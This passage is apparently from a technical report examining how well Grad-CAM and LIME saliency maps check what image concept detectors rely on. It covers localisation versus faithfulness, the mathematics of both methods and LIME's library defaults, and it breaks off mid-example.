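# Grad-CAM and LIME as checks on the output of a concept detector

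## Concept detectors and what a saliency map is asked to check

A concept detector is a model, or part of a model, that outputs a score for the presence of a named property in an input, such as "striped wing" in a photograph of a bird or "pleural effusion" (fluid around a lung) in a chest X-ray. The concept score is the number it outputs for one concept on one image. This score does not show which part of the image produced it. Grad-CAM and LIME are two methods for explaining the score. They are called post-hoc because they are applied after the model is trained and leave it unchanged. Both produce a saliency map, or heatmap, which marks how much each region of the image contributed to one output according to the method. Grad-CAM computes its map from activity inside the network, and LIME from how the score changes when parts of the image are removed.

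People use saliency maps to check a concept detector. If the "striped wing" score is high and the map highlights the wing, the detection seems to rest on the right evidence. If the map highlights the branch behind the bird, the detector seems to have learned something other than striped wings. Both inferences assume that the map correctly shows which parts of the image the detector relied on.

### Forms of concept detector

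*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, lists scenes, whole objects, parts, materials, textures and colours as kinds of concept. A concept can also combine kinds, as "striped wing" combines a part with a texture. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function from images to the interval from 0 to 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and the values between are degrees of presence. This definition covers detectors built in very different ways.

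The smallest concept detector is a single unit inside a network trained for another purpose. *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, compared the units of several image networks with pixel-level annotations of about 1,200 concepts. It counted a unit as a detector for "lamp" if the regions where the unit responded most strongly overlapped enough with the annotated lamps. More often, researchers train a separate classifier, usually linear, on the activations of an already trained network, using images with and without the concept. The direction that a linear classifier learns in the network's activation space is called a concept activation vector.

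In a concept bottleneck model, the detectors are a layer of the model itself. The network first predicts a list of concepts, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The bird model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to classify birds into 200 species. A text-image similarity score needs no concept labels. A model such as CLIP places pictures and phrases in one shared space, and the closeness of a photograph to the words "striped wing" serves as the concept score. A third kind of detector, the multi-label tagger, is a classifier with one output per tag, any number of which can be high at once. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes one trained with roughly 18,000 tags on six million stock photographs.

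A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each channel of a layer produces a grid of activations, called its feature map, with high values where the channel's pattern occurs. The grid is coarse. In the sign-language recogniser from *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a late layer has 14 × 14 cells, each covering a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which is too large to separate one finger from the next. The bars on a small bird's wing might fill one or two cells.

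A gradient is the rate at which an output would change if one activation or pixel changed very slightly and everything else stayed fixed. It describes the output's behaviour only near the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because the input increased.

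Grad-CAM starts from the pre-softmax score, or logit, which is the raw number a network computes for a class before softmax turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. After softmax, the probability of one class can rise simply because the score of another fell. Most concepts can occur together, as when a bird has a striped wing and a black bill, so concept detectors commonly pass each raw score t through a separate sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

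### The pixels behind a concept, and the concept behind a class

Suppose a bird model gives "striped wing" a score of 0.9 and then identifies the bird as a woodpecker. The literature has tools for investigating both which pixels produced the 0.9 and how much that score contributed to "woodpecker", and the two answers are easy to confuse.

A concept's contribution to the class is measured without reference to locations in the image. In a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues measure it by overwriting the concept's value and recomputing the class. For concept activation vectors, the usual tool is TCAV, which takes the gradient of a class score along the concept's direction and reports the share of images in which that gradient is positive. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) applied TCAV to "dog" in a network with 1,000 classes. A step in the dog direction raised the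 scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, and those of most unrelated classes about half the time, as expected by chance. These percentages show that the dog direction matters to the breeds, but not whether the dog concept's score came from the dog or from something else in the image, such as a sofa.

A saliency map can check a concept detection only if it is computed from the concept score. A map computed for the species can be mistaken for such a check. For example, a map for "woodpecker" may correctly highlight the bird's head and bill while the "striped wing" score depends on tree bark. *SL-CBM* (2026) computes separate maps for concepts and classes and compares each set with its own annotated masks.

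### Localisation and faithfulness

Localisation is the degree to which a map overlaps the place where people say the concept is. Two measures of it turn up constantly.

Intersection over union, or IoU, needs a marked region, so one first picks a threshold and keeps the part of the map above it. With M for that part and A for the region that annotators outlined,

IoU = |M ∩ A| / |M ∪ A|,

the area they share divided by the area that either covers. If the wing takes up 1,200 pixels, the marked part of the map 1,000, and 600 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 600 / 1,600, or 0.375. Perfect agreement gives 1. What counts as good varies a great deal with the purpose. Bau and colleagues, who add up the areas over a whole dataset before dividing, accepted a unit as a concept detector at anything above 0.04; other thresholds gave other numbers of detectors but left the ranking of the networks much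 the same.

The pointing game is more forgiving. Zhang and colleagues take the single highest point of the map and count a hit if it falls on an annotated instance of the object or within 15 pixels of it. Accuracy is the share of hits in each object category, averaged over categories. Because only the peak counts, a map can score a hit even when most of its heat lies elsewhere. It can also score hits by luck. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent, while a plain gradient map from one of the networks they tested scored 79.3. On the more crowded COCO images, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7. A pointing-game figure without such a baseline is close to meaningless. Simple baselines are still needed in recent work. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a trivial spatial control came first on the main localisation measure.

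Both calculations compare a map with an outline drawn by a person. Neither measures faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the output (here, the detector's score) depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language systems, but its reasoning also applies to images. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Human labels, such as the outline of a wing, are also unsuitable for testing faithfulness, because they record what the model ought to use.

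Suppose most of the striped birds in the "striped wing" detector's training set clung to tree trunks, and the detector learned to respond to bark. Bark is then a spurious cue, a feature that appears alongside the concept in the training data but isn't the concept itself. A faithful map of a detection will mark the trunk, so it will do badly on IoU and in the pointing game. A method that tends to mark high-contrast patches near the middle of any photograph will mark the wing and do well on both measures, even though it is wrong about what the detector responds to.

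*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) shows that a saliency map can match radiologists' annotations better while matching the classifier's behavior worse. The paper introduces PACE, a way of reading a map out of a chest X-ray classifier, and compares it with an ordinary class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM. PACE matched radiologists' boxes better at loose overlap thresholds and no better at strict ones. It was worse at matching how the classifier's output changed when parts of the image were hidden, on all three network architectures and in every training run. Each comparison used the same classifier for both maps, so differences between classifiers can't explain the result.

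In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with an added reward for Grad-CAM maps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped, and compared it with the same network trained normally. Pointing-game accuracy rose from 27 to 36 per cent. They also ran three faithfulness tests, each of which removes or restores parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. One score improved, one got worse and one did not change. The result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM itself, because the added reward changed the model as well as its maps and they used a single random seed. It does show that localisation can improve without faithfulness improving.

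The literature uses "faithfulness" loosely. *CHiQPM* (2025) measures the share of Grad-CAM heat that falls on the segmented bird and reports it as faithfulness, reasoning that the bird is the region responsible for the classification. That reasoning assumes what needs to be tested. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) also uses "spatial faithfulness" for how near a concept's activation lies to the matching body part, which this report calls localisation.

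### Four situations, two pictures

When the bird is on its tree trunk, the detector uses either the wing or the background, and the saliency map shows this either correctly or incorrectly. These four combinations produce only two different maps, one highlighting the wing and one highlighting the background.

| | Map true to the detector | Map false to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector uses the wing | Heat on the wing | Heat on the background |
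| Detector uses the background | Heat on the background | Heat on the wing |

Heat on the wing could mean that the detector is sound and the map is accurate, or that the detector is faulty and the map is wrong. Heat on the background could mean that the detector is faulty and the map is accurate, or that the detector is sound and the map is wrong. The map alone can't show which explanation is correct in either case. Someone misled by heat on the background may throw away or retrain a detector that worked. Someone misled by heat on the wing puts a faulty detector into use with more confidence than before. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending prediction, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

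The map is still evidence, and Bayes' rule says how much. After seeing heat on the wing, the odds that the detector uses the wing are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(heat on wing | detector uses wing) / P(heat on wing | detector uses background).

Suppose a method marks the wing in 90 of 100 images when the detector uses the wing, and in 80 of 100 when it uses the background. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so if the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a map that marks the wing shifts the odds to only about 53 to 47 in favor of the wing. The maps are almost useless as a check, even though they look right in most images. To estimate the two probabilities, someone has to know what a detector uses from a source other than the maps.

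Zhang and colleagues ran into the ambiguity with their tagger. On one family photograph, the map for "father" fell mostly on the child, which they took to mean that the tagger's "father" may depend heavily on a child being present. On another image, the map for one bathroom fitting fell on a different one, which they attributed to faucets and sinks so often appearing together. Both explanations are sensible, but they assume that the network caused the displacement, and the pictures would have looked the same if the map had been wrong instead.

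The obvious remedy is to test the detector without the map, by covering the wing and seeing whether the score drops. This helps, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the altered image may be unnatural, and that the score can fall simply because the network saw nothing like it in training. They report that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) goes further and calls it impossible to tell whether the method or the network is at fault for an erroneous heatmap. That is too strong as a general rule, because an experimenter who builds a detector around a deliberately planted cue knows in advance what it relies on and can mark the map right or wrong. For a detector whose cue is not known in advance, the claim seems about right.

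The table also oversimplifies. A detector can use both the wing and the bark, while a map highlights only one of them. This is part of why Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree.

### Why accuracy on held-out images is not enough

Saliency maps may seem unnecessary if the detector is right about striped wings on images that it never saw in training, because its output is correct whichever pixels it used.

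Held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images. If striped birds sit on trunks in the training images, they also do in the held-out images, and a stripe detector that has only learned to recognise bark passes the test. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can achieve high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. This could easily happen with their bird labels. Because the original annotations were noisy, they gave every bird of a species the majority label, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, they labelled all crows that way. A detector can then predict the wing label correctly by recognising a crow from its head.

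Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a detector can be without learning from the concept itself. For each of 148 object concepts, they trained an ordinary linear classifier on a network's activations, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then trained a second classifier to accept images without the object that the first had wrongly accepted, so the second never saw a positive example of the concept. On held-out images, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81 per cent and the second classifiers 74. The directions learned by the two classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". The ordinary classifiers therefore probably also owed a good part of their accuracy to context. The study used small training sets and one network, and larger sets might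 reduce the problem, but 50 examples of each kind is a realistic number for someone who wants a detector for a new concept.

Accuracy figures and heatmaps also differ in how many images they cover. An accuracy figure averages over many images without showing what evidence the detector used, while a heatmap, as Schwalbe stresses, is local and concerns only the image it was made for. A striped-wing detector with 95 per cent accuracy and a dozen reassuring maps could still fail on a striped bird photographed against open sky.

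## How Grad-CAM turns a concept score into a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping to explain convolutional networks. Most of their examples are classes such as "tiger cat", but the paper also includes maps for captions and for answers to questions about a picture. The method works with any number that is differentiable with respect to the network's feature maps, including a concept score. Grad-CAM is still widely used. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) reports 31,032 citations for it and 3,748 for Grad-CAM++, a later refinement.

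### From the score to the picture

The network first processes the photograph as usual. Grad-CAM keeps the raw score y for "striped wing" (the value before the sigmoid) and the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer. Aₖ(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j of the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of cells in each map. The heatmap can't recover detail finer than these cells.

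The software next computes the gradient of the score with respect to each activation, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). It backpropagates a 1 from the chosen output and a 0 from every other output, stopping at the chosen layer. This step discards information about how the score would respond to larger changes in the activations.

With a sigmoid detector, Grad-CAM produces almost the same heatmap from the raw score as from the probability p. By the chain rule, using p multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p), which is positive and the same for all cells, so the final rescaling cancels it. A softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, so a "tiger cat" heatmap computed from it could highlight a region just because that region lowered the "boxer" score.

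Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over the grid, which leaves one weight per feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The average discards where in the grid a feature mattered, so heat can appear on cells that had no influence on the score. The weights combine the feature maps into a single grid, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, completes it:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

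The sum doesn't show which feature maps contributed to it. A cell where strong evidence for and against stripes cancels out has a total of zero, the same as a cell with no evidence either way. The ReLU then sets every cell whose total counts against the concept to zero.

To make a picture, the software rescales the grid, usually by dividing by its largest value, stretches it to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives these as the usual last steps for the whole family of CAM methods. The heatmap's smooth contours come from the stretching, which interpolates between neighbouring cells and adds no information.

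Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each, where A₁ responds to stripes and has weight 1, and A₂ responds to plain brown plumage and has weight −0.5.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Dividing by the maximum turns the 4 into a 1, and the heatmap has one bright corner. The plain plumage at the bottom right lowered the score, but it looks the same as the two cells where neither feature occurred.

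Someone who wants to know why a detector missed a striped wing needs the negative values that the ReLU sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant of Grad-CAM for this that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, and only the bottom-right cell is bright.

The Grad-CAM paper justifies the ReLU by its effect on localisation. Leaving it out raised the error in drawing a box around the main object of ImageNet photographs from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error slightly, to 58.19 per cent, but the paper notes that those maps looked a bit worse and that the measure doesn't fully capture how well a map separates classes, because most ImageNet images contain only one class. These are sensible reasons to use the ReLU for outlining objects, but they don't show that the negative cells were unimportant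 to the score.

### The link to class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks with a particular ending. Such a network pools each feature map into a single number and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. A linear concept detector trained on average-pooled features has the same form:

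y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here wₖ is the detector's weight for feature map k, and b is its bias, a constant that it adds whatever the image contains. Raising one activation by a small amount raises the average by 1/Z of that amount, so ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) equals wₖ/Z in every cell. Since all the gradients in a feature map are equal, averaging them loses nothing, and αₖ = wₖ/Z. The Grad-CAM weights are the detector's own weights divided by a constant, and the rescaling cancels the constant. Substituting them and changing the order of the sums gives

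y − b = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The inner sum is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Its cells add up to the score minus the bias, so for this kind of detector the map shows exactly how much each position in the last layer contributes to the score.

The four-cell example can be used to check this. With Z = 4, the detector's weights must be 4 and −2. The two feature maps have averages of 1 and 0.5, so the score without the bias is 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The cells of the map before the ReLU, 4 and −1, also add up to 3. After the ReLU they add up to 4, which no longer matches the score.

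Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little effect on classification. The lecture slides in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keep it in the formula. The bias matters for a concept detector with a sigmoid because it sets how much evidence the detector needs to change a no to a yes, yet it has no location in the image.

Many networks have several layers between the last feature maps and the score, so no single weight belongs to each feature map. Using CAM on these networks requires replacing those layers and retraining. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the version of VGG-16 (a standard image classifier) modified for CAM misclassified 33.4 per cent of images, against 30.4 per cent for the original. Grad-CAM needs no such change, and it localised objects about as well. Its localisation error was 56.5 per cent against CAM's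 57.2 for the network's top prediction, and 46.4 per cent against 45.1 over the top five. In these networks, though, the gradients generally differ from cell to cell, and the exact division of the score no longer holds.

### Why the account stops short of the pixels

Even for a linear detector on pooled features, what the map divides exactly is the score over cells of the last layer. On the photograph, each cell takes up a small square, but its activation depends on a much larger area, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that area for a simple chain of layers:

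r = 1 + Σₗ (fₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where fₗ is the width of the filter in layer l and each s is the number of positions by which an earlier layer's filter moves at a time. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 this comes to 196 pixels, in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The heatmap draws the same cell as a square of 16 pixels. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *receptive field*, the software library that goes with the article, list a width of 483 pixels. At that width every cell can depend on every pixel of a 224-pixel photograph.

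An experiment by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, illustrates the difference between cells and pixels. It used a VGG-like network whose final layers could not use the lower 9 of the 14 rows of cells in the last feature maps, or 64 per cent of the grid. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the photograph, lost all influence on the output, because the five remaining rows of cells depended on all the other pixels.

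Pixels inside a receptive field influence the cell very unequally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels reach the cell by many more paths through the network than pixels at the edge. The region with a noticeable effect is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to that number. The paper's proofs assume simplified networks, but its simulations with ReLUs gave nearly the same results. So the pixels under a hot cell usually do contribute, and reading the heatmap's cells as pixels is a fair approximation. But a cell over the branch beside a bird can be active because of the bars on the nearby wing,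 and the map then puts heat on the branch although the detector uses the wing. The map is still correct about the last layer, and the error comes from reading cells as pixels.

### The choice of layer and the coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its features are the most closely related to whole objects and their parts and it still has a spatial grid. In their trials with the "tiger cat" class on the networks VGG-16 and AlexNet, the shallower the layer, the worse the map located the cat. In a 200-layer ResNet, moving from one layer to the next usually changed the map little, except where the network shrinks its grid. They judged layers by how well the map picked out the cat, so a user who checks a detector with the recommended layer is using a setting chosen because it produces plausible maps.

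The last layer also has the coarsest grid. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applied Grad-CAM to skin images with a ResNet-18, whose last layer has 7 × 7 cells, so each value covers 32 × 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues found that even a 14 × 14 grid missed bicycles, which they attributed to the thin frames. Zhou and colleagues had met the same limit with CAM. They removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, another classifier, which enlarged its grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells. With that change and the new ending, localisation error fell from 60.1 to 56.4 per cent, but classification error rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. The finer map therefore came from a different, less accurate model.

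Guided Grad-CAM is meant to recover the detail without changing the network. It multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation carries the gradient back to the pixels and, at every ReLU, lets through only positive gradients at units that were active. The resulting map looks like a fine line drawing, but on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are almost identical. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map keeps the lines on the cat for "tiger cat" and the lines on the dog for "boxer".

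For the tiger cat, the product brings out the stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network used them, but the inference is shaky because the fine lines come from guided backpropagation, which would have drawn nearly the same ones for "boxer". The Grad-CAM factor only selects a region. Crisp bars in a Guided Grad-CAM picture of a "striped wing" detection would show that the heat was on the wing and that the wing has bars, but the detector could still have been responding to the wing's outline.

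### The founding experiments

In their 2016 paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's maps in several ways, on networks that are now outdated. The experiment closest to a test of faithfulness compared the maps with occlusion. They covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between those changes and the heat on the same patches. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 images, the correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for the contrastive version of Zhang and colleagues' method, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

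"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than all existing methods. The ranking of the methods gives this some support, but the correlation between the heatmap and the effect of covering each patch was only 0.254. The heatmap alone was therefore a poor guide to which patches mattered when covered. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because the covered images looked unnatural, rather than from the heatmaps themselves.

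Two studies with crowd workers tested whether the pictures help people. In one, 43 workers saw a map made from a photograph with two kinds of object and had to name the kind that the map explained. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Guessing between the two options would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The other study comes closer to checking a detector. It compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16 (their mean average precision on the PASCAL photographs was 69.20 and 79.09, respectively). It used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers couldn't judge the networks by their predictions. For each image, 54 workers saw one map from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided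 Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers therefore favoured the better network almost as clearly with guided backpropagation, an older method whose maps barely change from one class to another. Because the study used only one pair of networks, its results can't show whether the maps reveal reliability or simply look tidier for VGG-16. The study also didn't include plain Grad-CAM, the version people now mostly use.

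The most persuasive example is a classifier that distinguishes doctors from nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on the top 250 images for each word from a popular image search engine. The network did well on held-out images from that search engine but scored only 82 per cent on a separate test. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. A count of the training images supported this, since 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. Its maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

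Here the map led to a guess that people could check without it, by counting the men and women in the training images and looking at who was misclassified. Both checks supported the guess, which is the reason to believe that the heat on the faces was accurate. The rise from 82 to 90 per cent is weaker evidence, because balancing a lopsided training set would probably have improved the score whatever the maps had looked like. Someone could also have thought to count the men and women without seeing a heatmap.

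### What rescaling removes

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that people wouldn't notice, but in a way that made VGG-16 misclassify it. The network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, "boxer" about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the correct animals. They interpreted this as evidence that Grad-CAM's explanations are robust to alterations that cause the classifier to fail.

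That is a fair statement about localisation, but the same result is a warning for someone checking a detection. The network gave "tiger cat" almost no probability, yet the map for that class looked just as it would have if the probability had been close to 1. A user who saw only the map would have concluded that the network had detected the cat.

Grad-CAM can mark a cat even when the model gives "tiger cat" a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, partly because it starts from the raw score for that class, while the probability depends on the scores of all the classes. This probability means that the raw score for "airliner" was about 37 higher than the one for "tiger cat", but it doesn't show whether the cat's score fell or only the airliner's rose. If the cat's score hardly moved, the evidence for a cat was still in the feature maps, and the heatmap marked it correctly.

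The other is the division of the map by its own maximum, which applies equally to concept detectors with separate sigmoids. In a shorter paper of the same name, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) mention in passing that they normalise the heatmap for visualisation. After the division, the brightest point of any map with at least one positive cell is exactly 1, while a map with no positive cells stays blank. If the activations in the four-cell example were a hundred times weaker, the top left cell would hold 0.04 instead of 4, but the finished picture would be identical.

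Changing the bias also changes the score without changing the heatmap, even before any rescaling. With a bias of 0, the four-cell detector has a raw score of 3, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.95. With a bias of −5, the raw score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The feature maps and gradients are the same in both cases, so the heatmaps are identical, even though the detector detects the concept in the first case and rejects it in the second.

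A question-answering network in the 2016 paper shows the same thing without tampering. When the network is asked the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph, the map for "red" highlights the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlights the yellow cap. Grad-CAM can draw a map for any answer, including ones the network did not give.

The size of the values before rescaling carries some information about whether the concept is present. Selvaraju and colleagues used this information when they changed the pointing game so that a method could also declare an object absent if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold. They scored the maps for each network's five top predictions, some of which named objects that were not in the photograph. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58 per cent of cases and the contrastive method of Zhang and colleagues in 60.30 per cent. No such threshold can work once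 each map has been divided by its own maximum. The raw maximum cannot replace the concept score either, because it depends on the scale of each detector's weights and leaves out the bias. Each map therefore needs its concept score printed next to it.

Localisation measures have the same problem. To get a region from a map, Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20 per cent of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues keep everything above 15 per cent. Because these thresholds are relative to the maximum, any map that isn't blank yields a region. A "striped wing" detector can therefore get a high IoU on a bird whose stripes it failed to detect, unless the evaluation first excludes images with low concept scores.

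## How LIME fits a linear model to masked copies of an image

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. To explain a "striped wing" score, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different parts hidden, records the concept score of each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which parts are visible. The model's coefficients become the saliency map.

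### From the photograph to the patch weights

LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical study of the method, uses about a hundred patches per image. LIME then draws random patterns of ones and zeros, with one digit for each patch. For each pattern, it copies the image and covers the patches marked 0 with a fill value, such as plain grey. The detector then scores each copy.

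The result is a table with one row per copy, holding the pattern and the concept score. LIME gives each row a weight according to how close the copy is to the original photograph and fits a surrogate model to the table:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is covered, and d is the number of patches. The coefficient wⱼ estimates how much the concept score rises when patch j is visible. Finally, LIME displays the patches with the largest positive coefficients.

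Ribeiro and colleagues state the task as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. With f for the detector, x for the photograph and G for the set of permitted surrogate models, the explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the detector's scores near x. It is a weighted sum of squared errors over the copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

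where z is a copy and z′ is its pattern of ones and zeros. The closeness weight is an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the copy and the photograph, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the copies get less like the original. The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K patches and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K patches exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first choose them with the lasso, a regression method that drives many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen patches by least squares.

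### Settings and defaults

Each of these steps involves a choice. The table gives the defaults in the current public code of LIME.

| Setting | Default for images |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position |
| Fill value | The mean colour of each patch |
| Number of copies, including the original | 1,000 |
| Chance that a patch is covered | One half |
| Distance and kernel width | Cosine distance between patterns, 0.25 |
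| Linear model | Ridge regression with penalty 1 |
| Patches in the fit | All of them |
| Patches shown | The five with the largest positive weights |
| Outputs explained | The five with the highest scores |

LIME's code differs from the 2016 paper in several ways. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden patches, while the code replaces each patch with its own average colour. A comment in the code wrongly describes the fill as the mean colour of the whole image. The code's kernel also contains a square root that the paper's formula lacks, so a width of 0.25 in the software corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 in the paper. Finally, the paper uses a sparse model, while the code by default keeps every patch in the model and shows the user five of them.

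The change in sampling matters more. In the paper, the number of visible patches is itself drawn at random, so some copies are nearly intact and others nearly blank. The image code instead covers each patch independently with probability one half. With 100 patches, almost all copies have between 40 and 60 covered. Apart from the original, a run of 1,000 copies will practically never include one with more than three-quarters of its patches visible.

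The kernel cannot restore the missing near-copies. As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, the weight depends only on the share s of patches that are covered:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s))² / (2 · 0.25²))

A copy with 40 per cent of its patches covered gets a weight of 0.67, and one with 60 per cent covered gets 0.34. By default, LIME's "local" neighbourhood therefore consists of photographs with about half their content covered. Garreau and Mardaoui also show that when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, a patch's coefficient is the average score of the copies in which the patch is visible minus the average score of those in which it is covered.

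Segmentation is a particular concern for a stripe detector. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which introduces a modified version of LIME prompted by problems with medical images, lists zebra stripes, noise and partly hidden objects as things that disrupt the superpixels. Quickshift groups pixels partly by colour, so it may put the dark and light bars of a wing into different patches, leaving no single patch with a stripe pattern. The modified version lets the user draw the patches by hand, which helps if the user knows where the relevant parts are. Drawing them also builds the user's idea of the right evidence into the map before the detector has scored any copies.

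The size of the weights also depends on how many patches the segmentation splits the evidence into. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if a complete shape is visible. If the shape falls within one patch, that patch gets a weight of about 1. If the shape is spread over three patches, each gets about 0.25, because the other two are both visible in only a quarter of the copies.

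According to its documentation, LIME ignores the user's list of labels and explains the highest-scoring outputs unless the user turns this default off. If a detector scores a hundred concepts and misses a striped wing, a user who wants to know why may therefore find no map for "striped wing".

Other libraries implement LIME with different default settings. The R version from tidymodels uses 50 superpixels and fills masked areas with grey. DEEL-AI's Xplique library makes 150 copies and measures closeness by Euclidean distance. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original code, makes 5,000 copies and uses a kernel width of 25. The cosine distance here never exceeds 1, so at that width even a completely covered photograph has a weight above 0.999, and weighting by closeness has almost no effect. Readers can't reproduce a map from the description "LIME with default settings" alone, because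 the defaults depend on the library.

### A detector with three patches

Suppose a photograph has only three patches, the bird's head, its wing and the background, and the detector's score is

0.05 + 0.60 × wing + 0.25 × background

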